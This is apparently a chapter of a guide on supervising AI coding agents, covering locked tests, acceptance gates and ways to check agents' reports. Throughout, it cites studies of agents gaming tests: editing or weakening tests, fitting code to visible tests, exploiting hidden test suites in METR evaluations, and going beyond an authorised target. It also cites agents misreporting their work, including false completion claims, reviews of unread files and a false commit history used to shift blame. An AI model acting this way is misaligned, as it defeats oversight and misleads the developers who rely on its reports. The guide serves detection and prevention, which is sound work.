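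The same caution applies to OpenAI's own figures. In an evaluation with difficult or impossible tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The evaluation did not concern test files. A later note in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

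### How often it happens in ordinary work

Most tests in a real project do not contradict its specification, and tampering seems rare on ordinary tasks. Dhuri screened 504 steps on solvable tasks and found no added skip markers. Han and colleagues reported 7 cases of test hacking in 800 runs of their repair system.

*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared changes to real projects made with and without agents. Of the test functions that people modified without an agent, 0.49% lost every explicit assertion. With an agent's support, the share was 0.79%, and a few projects accounted for most of the cases. These figures don't include tests that still have an assertion but expect the wrong answer, like the altered changeover test. Agents also strengthened tests more often, adding at least one assertion to 23.5% of the test functions they modified in a typical project, compared with 19.6% for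 people making edits of the same size.

A supervisor shouldn't treat every edited test as an attempt to cheat. The risk of cheating is highest when the agent cannot find an honest way to make a test pass, which is also when the test's failure gives the supervisor important information.

### One set of runs, three results

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any public model it had tested with the same harness (METR, 2026). METR was measuring the model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It counts a success as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task forbids.

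| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

All three rows cover the same model and the same attempts. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement, and the middle one is especially uncertain because excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks.

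METR's examples also show that tests are hard to hide. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The agent must therefore have no access to hidden tests and must not see their results while it works.

### Seven protections

A supervisor can protect tests in the following ways, in roughly the order in which a project would add them:

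| Protection | What it adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | tells the agent that the contract takes priority and that it may stop | agents that ignore or reinterpret it |
| Read-only test files | blocks edits during the session | code fitted to the tests, and anything outside the locked folders |
| Rejection of edits to listed paths | keeps a changed test out of the accepted code | files missing from the list |
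| Restoring tests from a trusted commit before each run | runs the approved tests whatever the agent did to its own copy | code fitted to the tests, and altered files that the restoration does not cover |
| Count of tests collected and skipped | reveals deleted, skipped or undiscovered tests | wrong expected answers and weak assertions |
| Separate ownership | requires approval from someone other than the agent | whatever that person overlooks |
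| Hidden set, run only at acceptance | finds code that works only on the visible examples | behaviour that the hidden tests do not cover |

For the booking rules, the instruction can follow the sentence that worked for Ozer and Nti: "The contract takes priority over the tests. If a test contradicts it, leave the test failing, change neither the test nor the code to fit, and report the test and the line of the contract." This gives the agent an acceptable way to finish when a locked test is wrong, but the tests still need a lock.

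The lock should cover only the accepted tests. Agents often edit test files, usually for good reasons. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 6,728 patches by 18 models on SWE-bench Verified and found that 81.5% edited a test file. The tests that agents added or strengthened caught 68.1% of planted bugs, compared with 45.6% for the existing regression tests in the same files. A ban on all test edits would lose that benefit. The agent can put new tests in `tests/drafts/`, and the supervisor can move the good ones to the locked folder.

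To restore the tests, the gate takes a fresh copy of the agent's work on a separate machine, discards its version of the accepted tests and fetches the approved one:

```
rm -rf tests/rules
git checkout 4f2a91c -- tests/rules
pytest tests/rules
```

`4f2a91c` is the commit in which the supervisor approved the seven tests. The gate's settings should hold the full identifier, somewhere the agent cannot edit. `git checkout` replaces the old files but leaves any new ones the agent has added, so the folder has to be deleted first. Khatri scored agents in a similar way, restoring the test files to their original state before adding the developers' tests. Khatri also removed later commits from the project's history so that agents couldn't look up the answer.

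The gate should then check that seven tests were collected, all seven passed and none were skipped. Comparing the test names as well as the total catches an agent that deletes one test and adds another.

Separate ownership works even for a lone supervisor, as long as the agent's account cannot approve changes to the tests. The repository must also block changes that lack approval. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection without stopping the change. The supervisor can check which kind a project has by submitting a harmless test edit without approval and seeing whether the repository blocks it.

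The hidden test set for the booking rules can be small. It might use the same contract with other dates, such as a booking from 28 May to 2 June and a request that starts on 2 June. Code that recognises only the March dates will fail. The set should contain only tests that have never been in the agent's repository, because Git keeps deleted files in its history.

*SpecBench* (2026) measures the comparison as the score on the visible tests minus the score on the hidden ones. If the booking rules pass all seven visible tests and six of ten hidden ones, the gap is 40 percentage points. *SpecBench* calls this the reward hacking gap, but reward hacking doesn't cause every gap. Some agents in its trials stored the visible tests' answers in a lookup table, while others built features that worked separately but failed together. The second fault is ordinary incomplete work, so a person has to read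 the code to find out what caused a gap.

Each failure that the supervisor describes to the agent reveals something about the hidden tests. It is better to name the line of the contract that the code violates than to paste in the test, and to write a replacement test if the agent does learn the details.

### Shared test data and settings

A locked test can still end up checking something different if it depends on a file that isn't locked. Suppose the seven tests get their existing booking from a shared setup file, and the agent changes the departure date there from the 5th to the 4th. The test for a stay from the 5th to the 7th now passes even with "before or on" in the rule, because there is a free night between the two stays. The test file hasn't changed, and there are still seven tests.

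*FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, treats two such gaps as signs of reward hacking (raising a score without doing the intended work). One is weakening a test in a file outside the hidden tests used for grading. The other is changing the settings that decide which tests run or how assertions behave. The protected list therefore has to include the shared setup, the stored data and the test program's configuration, and the gate must restore all of them along with the tests.

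Files of expected output, often called golden files, need particular care because a program can regenerate them in bulk. Golden files regenerated from faulty code record the faulty output as correct. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance repairs by agents, found that 37% of 1,259 repairs changed at least one test file. Three repairs touched more than 100 test files each, and in one project most of the test files that Codex changed were regenerated golden files. Nobody is likely to read a hundred files closely. For the booking program, a quicker check is to run the changed tests on a scratch copy that contains the bug and confirm that they fail.

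### When the test is wrong

The strongest objection to locking tests is that people also write wrong tests, and there is good evidence that they do. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that at least 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in the tests or the description, which caused the tests to reject correct solutions.

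In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required specific implementation details. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the task, so a working solution that named the function differently failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked behaviour that was not in the description. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

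OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a model often failed them, so the 59.4% does not apply to tests in general. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500, which is still a lot for a collection that experts had already screened. OpenAI then recommended another collection, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some had tests that were too strict, while others had tests that checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass.

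Both collections reuse tests that developers wrote for their own changes, already knowing their own solutions. Tests written from a contract should have fewer of these faults, but can still have them. A test that calls an internal helper named `stays_overlap` is too narrow, because the contract specifies only `can_book`. A test that requires a refusal for stays longer than 30 nights is too wide, because the contract puts such limits out of scope. Before locking a test, the supervisor should be able to point to the line of the contract that supports each assertion. This check matters most for hidden tests, because the agent can't notice when one of them is wrong.

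Locking a wrong test is harmful because it leaves the agent no honest way to pass. If the agent also can't report the problem, the lock encourages it to fit the code to the test. *ImpossibleBench* supports both locking tests and giving the agent a way to report bad ones. Read-only files stopped the agents from editing tests, and permission to stop removed most of the remaining reasons for GPT-5 and o3 to look for another way to pass.

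### A procedure for changing a test

A project that locks its tests needs a regular way to correct them:

1. The agent leaves the test failing and makes a separate request, which names the test, its present expected result and the proposed one.
2. The request quotes the line of the contract that justifies the change. If no line does, the owner has to decide what the program should do, and the supervisor changes the contract first.
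3. A person approves or refuses the request with the contract open. A second agent can check the quotation, but it cannot give the approval.
4. Someone with write access to the tests makes the change in its own commit, with no program code in it.
5. The supervisor gives the gate the new trusted commit and brings the hidden tests into line. Only then does work on the code resume.

The separate commit matters because a rule and its test always look consistent when the same diff changes both. A changed expected result stands out in its own commit, and anyone can look up later who approved it and why.

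The agent's request to change the 5th-to-7th test fails at the second step. The only relevant line of the contract lets a guest arrive on the day another leaves, so the supervisor refuses and the agent has to fix the comparison. This takes about a minute.

Now suppose the owner does decide to keep every room empty for a night between stays. The supervisor updates the contract, then commits the two changed changeover tests on their own. They fail because the existing code still accepts same-day arrivals, which confirms that they check the new rule. The agent then changes "before" to "before or on" in both comparisons. This is the same code that caused the original bug, but it is now correct because the contract has changed.

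## Finishing one layer before starting the next

The supervisor can use locked tests to decide when a layer is finished, and sends the prompt for the next layer only after the current one has passed a fixed series of checks.

### The acceptance procedure

When the agent says a layer is complete, it submits a commit. The gate and the supervisor then work through seven steps:

1. Fetch the commit into an empty folder on a machine the agent doesn't control, and install the program from there. The agent's own folder may hold a file it never committed or a package it installed by hand, and a program that needs either will fail everywhere else.
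2. List every file that differs from the last trusted commit, and reject the work if a protected test, its data or its settings are on the list. This comes before any test run, because a pass from an altered test means nothing.
3. Run the layer's new tests, and check that the expected number ran.
4. Run all the tests of the layers below.
5. Run a few hidden tests written from the same contract.
6. Read the contract one line at a time, find the test that covers each line, and then read the diff. A person does this step.
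7. Tag the commit, which gives it a permanent name, and start the next layer from that tag.

If any step fails, the agent repairs the layer and the procedure starts again from the first step. The agent's account must not be able to move or delete tags.

### Accepting the booking rules

Storage has already passed, and the agent has now submitted the rules layer. It started from `4f2a91c`, the commit in which the supervisor approved the seven tests. The automatic steps need only a few commands:

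```
git clone --branch booking-rules "$REPO" accept && cd accept
git diff --no-renames --name-only 4f2a91c HEAD | grep -vE '^(rules|tests/drafts)/'
python -m pytest tests/rules
python -m pytest tests/storage
python -m pytest ../hidden/rules
```

The second line should print nothing, since the agent may change only `rules/` and its own draft tests. Suppose the agent has written "before or on" in both comparisons. The third line then shows five tests passing and two failing, for the stays from the 5th to the 7th and from the 1st to the 3rd. The agent corrects the first comparison and resubmits, but one test still fails. On the third attempt, all seven pass, as do the storage tests and the hidden tests.

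The supervisor now reads the contract and finds no test for the line about `StorageUnavailable`. The diff shows why that matters:

```
try:
    bookings = storage.bookings_for(room)
except storage.Unavailable:
    bookings = []
```

When storage fails, the code continues with an empty list. No booking clashes with an empty list, so `can_book` would approve every request until storage came back. All seven tests use a working storage layer, so they can't catch this bug. The supervisor writes an eighth test using mock storage that can be made to fail, commits it separately, and sends the layer back to the agent.

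Once everything passes, the supervisor tags the commit `rules-accepted`. If the agent later writes the service badly, the supervisor can discard the attempt and restart from the tag, which is often quicker than having the agent fix its own code.

### Ten agents without checks between stages

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when nobody checks the work between stages. It used 73 features from the histories of 53 public repositories, which developers had built in successive stages, 263 stages in all. Ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, received the requirements and interface contract for one stage at a time and built each stage on their own earlier code in one continuous session.

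Hidden tests checked every stage for new behaviour and regressions. The paper calls this check a "stage gate", but the agents never saw the results and received the next request whether the stage had passed or failed.

Across all agents, 62.7% of first stages passed, but only 28.5% of runs produced a working feature. Opus 5.5 did best, passing 83.6% of first stages and completing 49.3% of features. Agents completed features with two stages in 44.4% of runs and those with five or more in 1.5% (two runs). Of the 525 runs with at least one failed stage, only 14 ended with a working feature.

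What happened at one stage was closely associated with the outcome of the next:

| | After a passed stage | After a failed stage |
|---|---|---|
| Next stage's new tests passed | 70.2% | 22.6% |
| The same, averaged over 109 stages that had both kinds of run | 72.6% | 29.0% |
| Agent's own tests passed, but the hidden tests for new behaviour failed | 28.7% | 75.5% |

The last row gives the share of stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing. After a failure, the code was faulty in three quarters of the stages where those tests passed.

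In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so they had more trouble finding old errors than fixing them. Agents also ended 367 stages with one of their own tests failing, and in 321 they called the failure unrelated or older than their change. Running the same test on the stage's starting code would have settled the question, but they had done so in only 23 of those cases. Three language models labelled the session records by majority vote, and a human reviewer who had not seen their labels agreed on 56 of 60 stages about whether the agent had noticed an earlier error.

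In this study, regressions were much less common than new code that had never worked. Of the runs in which the whole feature worked, 3.3% broke existing behaviour in the repository. Of the runs in which every stage passed its new tests, 7.3% produced a finished feature that failed its final test of new behaviour. Alonso and colleagues found regressions in about a third of patches, but they used a small model.

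Of 273 runs that passed the tests for the last stage, 69 failed the test of the whole feature, so passing the newest layer's tests is not enough for acceptance. Missing or mismatched interfaces caused about 140 of the 1,304 failures on new behaviour, because the hidden tests could not compile against the agent's code. Most of the missing names were in a specification the agent had received. A script that imports every name in the contract and checks the inputs each one takes would catch many such faults in seconds.

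### What the study leaves open

These results are a good reason to check between stages, but they don't measure how much the checks help. No group of agents had to pass a check before starting the next stage, so there is nothing to compare with.

The gap between 70.2% and 22.6% also has more than one cause. An agent can fail both stages because the feature is difficult, even if the second attempt inherits no fault from the first. Wang and colleagues partly controlled for this by comparing runs at the same stage of the same feature, and most of the gap remained. But weaker agents probably account for more of the failed runs in that comparison. The gap also appeared within each agent's results, though the study did not adjust for feature and agent together.

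The session records show more directly that errors from earlier stages wholly caused 47.1% of failures at later stages and partly caused another 25.9%. Catching such an error early helps only if the agent can then repair it, and the agents in this study never received a failure report.

### The arithmetic of inherited errors

A small calculation shows how much depends on repair. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Take three layers: storage, the booking rules and the service. The first works with probability 0.627, and each of the others works with probability 0.702 if the layer before it does. Without checks, the chance that all three work is

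0.627 × 0.702 × 0.702 ≈ 0.31.

Now put a gate after each layer that catches every failure, and suppose the agent manages to repair half of the failed layers. A layer that works at the first attempt with probability *p* then ends up working with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)/2. This gives 0.8135 for the first layer and 0.851 for each of the others, and the chance that all three work is

0.8135 × 0.851 × 0.851 ≈ 0.59.

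The gate also makes faults easier to find. In the remaining 41% of cases, the supervisor knows which layer is broken and has built nothing on top of it. Without gates, the 69% of programs that contain a fault may look just like the finished ones.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- A layer is as hard to build as a stage in the study. Layers may be easier, because their boundaries are cleaner, or harder.
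- The gate misses no faults and rejects no good code. If it caught only half of the failures, the result would be about 43%.
- Half of the repairs succeed. This figure is invented.
- A repaired layer is as good a foundation as one that worked the first time. The 0.702 comes from runs that had just passed a stage, which probably include more of the easier features, so 59% is likely to be too high.
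- Without a gate, no faulty layer is ever put right later. That is nearly true of the study, where 14 of 525 runs recovered.

The 0.702 rate is also based only on tests for new behaviour. With regression tests included, the rate when every earlier stage has passed is 0.701, which is practically the same.

### Trials with failure reports

In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of giving a coding agent its requirements. They tested 12 models in Claude Code on 61 development tasks from 34 repositories. The agent received all the requirements at the start, received them in stages, or received them in stages with reports of what had failed and up to two repair attempts per stage.

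| Condition | Tasks completed | Mean tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| All requirements at the start | 40.3% | 6.9 million |
| Requirements in stages | 51.6% | 12.1 million |
| Stages with failure reports | 64.1% | 17.8 million |

The success rate was about 12 percentage points higher when failure reports were available (95% interval 8.3 to 17.1), but the reports did not cause all of this gain. Each condition was a separate run, and 119 pairs of model and task succeeded only with reports available, while 28 succeeded only without them. In 57 of the 119 successes, the agent never received a report, so it must have done better for some other reason, such as ordinary variation between runs.

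Repair was also far less successful than the illustration assumes. Agents fully repaired only 15.4% of 733 failed stages, and the second attempt added little to the first. At that rate, repair raises the chance of three working layers from 31% to about 38%, rather than to the illustration's 59%. But 15.4% may understate the repair rate in a project that holds back each layer until the previous one works. Agents in the study received the next request even when both repair attempts had failed, so one unrepaired fault could make several later stages fail, each of which counted against the agent.

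In one run, Grok 4.6 repaired the first of six stages of a chat program, then introduced an error in the second that stopped the program from running properly. It spent the remaining four stages adding features to the broken program and finished with one of the six requirements met. A gate between stages would have stopped it at the second stage.

In 19 of 91 cases where the agent fixed the requirement in question, another stated requirement still failed, so the acceptance procedure starts again from the beginning after every repair. The need to rerun older tests varied by model. When later stages rechecked requirements that had worked, all 57 still worked for GPT-6 Astra, while 13 of 46 failed for Grok 4.6.

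Even with feedback from tests, coding agents complete fewer changes when they build on their own earlier code than when they start from clean code. In *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026), agents made changes one at a time and received the output of failing tests for up to three rounds per change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 66.25% of 80 changes when each started from the human developers' code, but 43.75% when it had to build on its own earlier work. Across all five models, the rates were 54% and 40%.

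The trial did not measure the effect of feedback, because both conditions included it. An agent that continued from its own code also carried a longer conversation, so the difference between the conditions combines the effects of the code and the conversation. Another language model classified 20 of Sonnet's 45 failures as cases where the agent had gone back to work on an earlier request. A supervisor can avoid this confusion by opening a new session for each layer and giving it the tagged code and the contracts, but not the old conversation.

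*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent the next request only if its code passed all the tests so far, with no chance to repair a failure. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.9 when each request started from correct reference code and 44.0 when it worked from its own code, even counting the best of four attempts. For most other agents, the gap was 22 to 40 points. These gaps overstate the effect of agents building on their own code, because every request after a failure scored zero, including those the agent might have completed.

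None of these trials tested the full procedure, in which a failed layer blocks the next until somebody repairs it. The best estimate of the benefit is Feng and colleagues' 12 points, which is probably partly due to chance and doesn't include anything that blocking would add.

### What passing tests miss

In the sixth step, a person reads the contract and the diff. This is the slowest step, and a supervisor will be tempted to skip it when all the tests pass. In a review METR published in March 2026, project maintainers would not have merged about half of 296 patches that had passed their tests. Maintainers have to work with the code afterwards, and they can reject a patch for reasons that behavioural tests don't measure.

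One such reason is that the code becomes harder to change. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), 15 agents repeatedly extended their own solutions to 36 problems. The best agent passed 14.8% of the 196 checkpoints, and none solved a whole problem. In 77% of the runs, complexity became more concentrated, and in 75.5%, redundant code increased. Human-written Python projects also got worse over time, but less often and by smaller margins. In the booking program, a supervisor might notice that the service contains a second copy of the overlap rule. Both copies would pass every test until somebody changed one.

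Code with security faults can also pass its tests. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave seven agent systems tasks that involved writing or repairing Python code with known security risks. They confirmed that in 170 of 1,030 runs, the code passed the available functional checks but was still vulnerable. The agent had left out a necessary protection in about half of these runs, added a new weakness in 31%, and provided inadequate protection in the rest.

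In one task, a program built a system command from user-supplied text, which allowed an attacker to insert commands. The agent limited the length of the text and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless text. Some of the seven systems included a second agent as reviewer, but in the confirmed cases the reviewers did not stop the faults either.

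All seven systems used GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model, so the rate of one run in six is weak evidence about current agents. The reason the tests missed the faults does not depend on the model. If the storage layer puts the room identifier straight into the text of a database query, tests with rooms 1 and 2 will pass, but a visitor who sends query code instead of a room number might read or delete other guests' bookings.

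Bai and colleagues found their candidates partly with Bandit, a free program that searches Python code for known dangerous patterns. A supervisor can add it to the automatic steps, but it will miss some faults and give some false warnings. The person reading the storage diff should still check every place where text from a guest enters a query.

### Building one thin path first

Finishing the layers from the bottom up means nobody can book a room until the fourth layer is ready, so a mistake in the contracts themselves may stay hidden until three accepted layers depend on it. The alternative is to start with one simple request and build just enough of every layer to carry it from the page to storage and back. Programmers call this a walking skeleton or a tracer bullet.

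Suppose the page treats "5 March" as midnight UTC and then converts it to the guest's local time. For a guest in New York, the date becomes 4 March. The tests of the storage, rules and service layers still pass because they supply correct dates. One booking made from a browser set to New York time would expose the fault in the first hour.

Feng and colleagues found this kind of problem often. In the condition with failure reports, 263 runs failed, 57 of them mainly because working code was not connected to the part of the program that users reach. In 198 of the 263, the agent either hadn't tested the user's route or had tested a substitute for it. For example, an internal function passed a custom test while the address that users called still ran the old code.

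A thin path also has risks. The agent needs write access to every layer while it builds the path, so limits on what it can edit give little protection. The result also looks more finished than it is. If the first version of `can_book` returns "yes" for every request, the page will accept a booking for any dates, and the owner may think the program works. Worse, an agent in a later session may treat the placeholder as the real booking rule.

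The two methods combine well if the thin path counts as a test of the contracts and not as the first version of the program:

1. The supervisor writes the contracts, and one session builds the path for a single request, a stay in room 1 from the 3rd to the 5th. One test makes this booking through the page and checks that it reaches storage.
2. Each placeholder handles only that request and stops with a "not built yet" error for anything else. An unfinished rule then can't pass for a finished one.
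3. The supervisor corrects the contracts where the path has shown them to be wrong, and locks them.
4. The agent replaces the placeholders one layer at a time from the bottom, and each layer goes through the acceptance procedure. The gate runs the booking test along with the others every time.

The placeholders get no acceptance tag, and the agent must not treat them as examples of how the program should work. As soon as the rules layer passes, the supervisor can extend the service and page placeholders to pass along a request for the 5th to the 7th and see whether a guest would get the room.

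No trial has compared this order with strict bottom-up work. Most stages in Wang's and Feng's studies extended a feature that users could already try, so they were closer to a growing thin path than to separate layers. Their results support checking each step, whichever order is used. For a program as small as the guest house's, with contracts that fit on a few pages, the thin path may take an hour and reveal nothing. It is most useful when the contracts depend on something the supervisor can't verify by reading, such as how a browser sends a date or what an outside payment service returns.

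## Finding bugs the agent did not report

If no test covers a fault, the agent's report may be the supervisor's only early warning of it. Agents' reports are wrong often enough in ordinary use that a supervisor needs a routine for checking them.

### What developers objected to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real sessions, analysed 20,574 conversations between developers and coding agents from 1,639 repositories. GPT-5.4 searched each session for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer asked for or meant, and the developer objected. A second pass discarded nearly half of the candidates for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118 episodes.

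| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or a fault | 11.56% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.87% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several labels. In one case of misreporting, the developer asked the agent to confirm, item by item, that a task was complete and the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a column the feature needed.

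In most episodes (90.50%), the only harm was wasted effort and lost trust for the developer, but 11 did damage that was hard to reverse. Only 1,504 episodes were visibly resolved in the logs. Of these, the agent corrected the problem after the developer objected in 91.49%, the developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. These figures understate how often agents correct themselves, because an error that an agent fixed before anyone complained would not normally count as an episode.

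Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes per user message fell, while the shares of episodes involving broken constraints and misreported work rose. Because there were fewer episodes per message, the larger share does not show that false reports became more frequent. The rise in misreporting was also not significant within editor or command-line sessions taken separately. Misreporting occurred in 26.66% of command-line episodes and 20.36% of editor episodes, and command-line sessions are concentrated in the later months, so the changing mix may explain part of the rise. The rise in broken constraints was significant in both settings.

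The study counts only objections that developers voiced, so it misses bugs they repaired without comment or never found. The logs came from developers who chose to publish them, and a model labelled the episodes. Two experts accepted 93% of a sample of 200 episodes as genuine, and the model's labels for what went wrong matched the experts' in 84% of 100 cases. The 22.58% is a share of the episodes, not of sessions or reports, so a supervisor can't use it to estimate how many reports to distrust.

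### False claims in ordinary reports

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) estimated that rate in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They drew 500 sessions at random from one of the two collections Tang had used, took one report from each where they could, and compared 435 of the reports with the records of the agent's work. They found at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support in 162 reports (37.24%), and two or more in 100 of those. This is direct evidence of misreporting, but not every such report hid a bug. Some gave a wrong count or stated a guess about a cause as fact.

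Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, often alongside real edits and passing tests:

| Agent's claim | Evidence behind it | What the evidence did not show |
|---|---|---|
| "Done" | 225 passing tests and a successful push | the push had gone to the wrong repository |
| Production is "deployed and healthy" | a healthy result from the server | the result described the previous version |
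| A plugin "should start normally" | a test with a mock client | the plugin hung with the real program |
| "All clean" | one line of a code checker's output, which the agent had filtered | whether the checker had found errors |

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents had read the files they claimed to have reviewed. They gave twelve models five review tasks, such as a security audit, and collected 1,140 runs. They counted a file as read if a single line unique to it appeared in the output of the agent's tools. Even by this low standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap.

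Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed more, 76.8%, but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates don't apply to a review of one small layer. They also developed the tasks mainly with Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

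Anthropic and OpenAI now look for this problem themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 5 models, which describe the models' tests and risks, include scores for "false completion claims". In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can delegate work to subagents and pass on their claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic.

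In Smyth's trial, the three GPT-5.6 models hid or denied the gap in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, and the three Claude models did so in 73% of theirs (138 of 189). These figures come from a different test than the companies' scores, so they neither confirm nor refute them. The trial also did not include Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) lists more serious individual cases. One agent repeatedly claimed to have reversed an unauthorised configuration change when it had not. Another caused a crash and then cited a false commit history that placed the blame elsewhere. These cases don't show how often agents make such false claims, but a developer could have disproved both in a minute by checking the files and the Git history.

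### Bugs the agent never noticed

An agent can also fail to report a bug because nothing in the session pointed to it. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 pairs of changes from 35 open-source projects. In each pair, the first change completed its task but introduced a bug, which developers fixed in the second change a median of 88 days later. The researchers gave agents only the first task, then used hidden tests to check whether the agents had completed it and whether their code had the same bug.

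In one pair, the developers of pytest changed how it recognises a virtual environment, a folder of installed packages that it should not search for tests. The new code looked for Python's standard marker file, which the package manager conda did not create, so pytest began collecting tests from packages that conda had installed. Users reported widespread breakage 23 days after the merge.

Across eleven models, agents completed 60.7% of the tasks on average, but only 14.8% without the later defect. Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 24.5% without it. On average, only about a quarter of the completed tasks were free of the defect.

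Five of the models also received a description of the defect and the code that needed repair, and they fixed 91.2% of the defects. Without the description, the same models had completed the task and avoided the defect in 19.9% of cases. The comparison is a little uneven because the lower score required both, and many of the repairs were easier than the original tasks. Still, the agents could write most of the repairs once somebody had described the defect.

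These results show that the agents missed defects, but not that they misreported their work, because Patel and colleagues did not examine what the agents said about it. The results also do not show that agents are worse than people, because the study includes only defects that the original developers had missed too.

Patel and colleagues then tried asking for more care. One prompt told the agent to consider edge cases and details missing from the task. In another condition, the agent reviewed and repaired its own patch after finishing. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed without the later defect, followed by the share completed at all:

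| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt about edge cases | Review of its own patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.4% / 84.4% | 31.6% / 82.5% | 24.1% / 69.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.5% / 77.8% | 32.5% / 75.5% | 35.8% / 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.0% / 59.9% | 13.7% / 44.8% | 18.4% / 57.1% |

With the edge-case prompt, two models found more defects and broke little working code, but the third found fewer defects and broke more working code. When the models reviewed their own work, they found more defects but also broke working code.

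Agents avoided 18.5% of the defects that raised an error, but 12.5% of those that silently produced a wrong answer. Some code turns a defect that would have raised an error into one that silently produces a wrong answer.

### Code that hides errors

When an operation fails in Python, it normally raises an exception, which stops the function and passes the error to its caller. Code can catch the exception and deal with it, or catch it and carry on as if nothing had happened, which programmers call swallowing it. Suppose the agent writes the booking service like this:

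```
def request_stay(room, arrival, departure):
    try:
        if can_book(room, arrival, departure) == "no":
            return "Room taken"
        storage.save(room, arrival, departure)
    except Exception:
        log.warning("booking problem")
    return "Booked"
```

This code works correctly when the request is valid and storage is working. If storage fails, the guest sees "Booked" but the guest house has no record of the stay. The same happens to the second of two guests who request the room at the same moment, because the service ignores the rejection from storage. A guest who enters a departure date before the arrival date also sees "Booked".

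A related fault is returning a default value after an error, as the rules layer did when it treated a failed read from storage as an empty list of bookings. A third fault is the silent fallback, where storage might read last night's backup if the database doesn't respond, and so miss this morning's bookings. Fallbacks are often reasonable (for example, an old photograph of a room is better than none), but the contract has to allow them and the program should record each use.

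A better service catches only the error it knows how to handle:

```
    if can_book(room, arrival, departure) == "no":
        return "Room taken"
    try:
        storage.save(room, arrival, departure)
    except storage.Overlap:
        return "Room taken"
    return "Booked"
```

All other errors now reach the page, which can tell the guest that the booking failed.

Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, argues that AI systems write more error-hiding code than people do, because training penalises a crash more than a wrong result. To test the first half of this claim, Parris built a scanner for such patterns and ran it on 955 files attributed to agents and 955 written by people, matched by language and size. The agents' files had 0.435 high-severity findings each, compared with 0.242 in the human files. The counts for individual patterns are less uniform:

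| Pattern | Agents' files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
| Swallowed or broadly caught exceptions | 263 | 185 |
| Safety checks relaxed in some environments | 23 | 13 |
| Fallbacks scattered through the code | 33 | 35 |
| Empty return values that may mean failure | 30 | 32 |
| Degraded results presented as normal | 43 | 45 |
| Background tasks that nothing supervises | 80 | 96 |

The figures support only a tentative claim about exceptions, and no claim about defaults or fallbacks. Parris gives no significance test for the main gap, and a few files can dominate such counts. In an earlier pilot, one human-written file accounted for 22 of the 32 high-severity findings in its group. The matching also ignored what the programs were for, although a program that calls outside services has more errors to catch than one that formats text. Parris also warns that not every flagged pattern is a defect.

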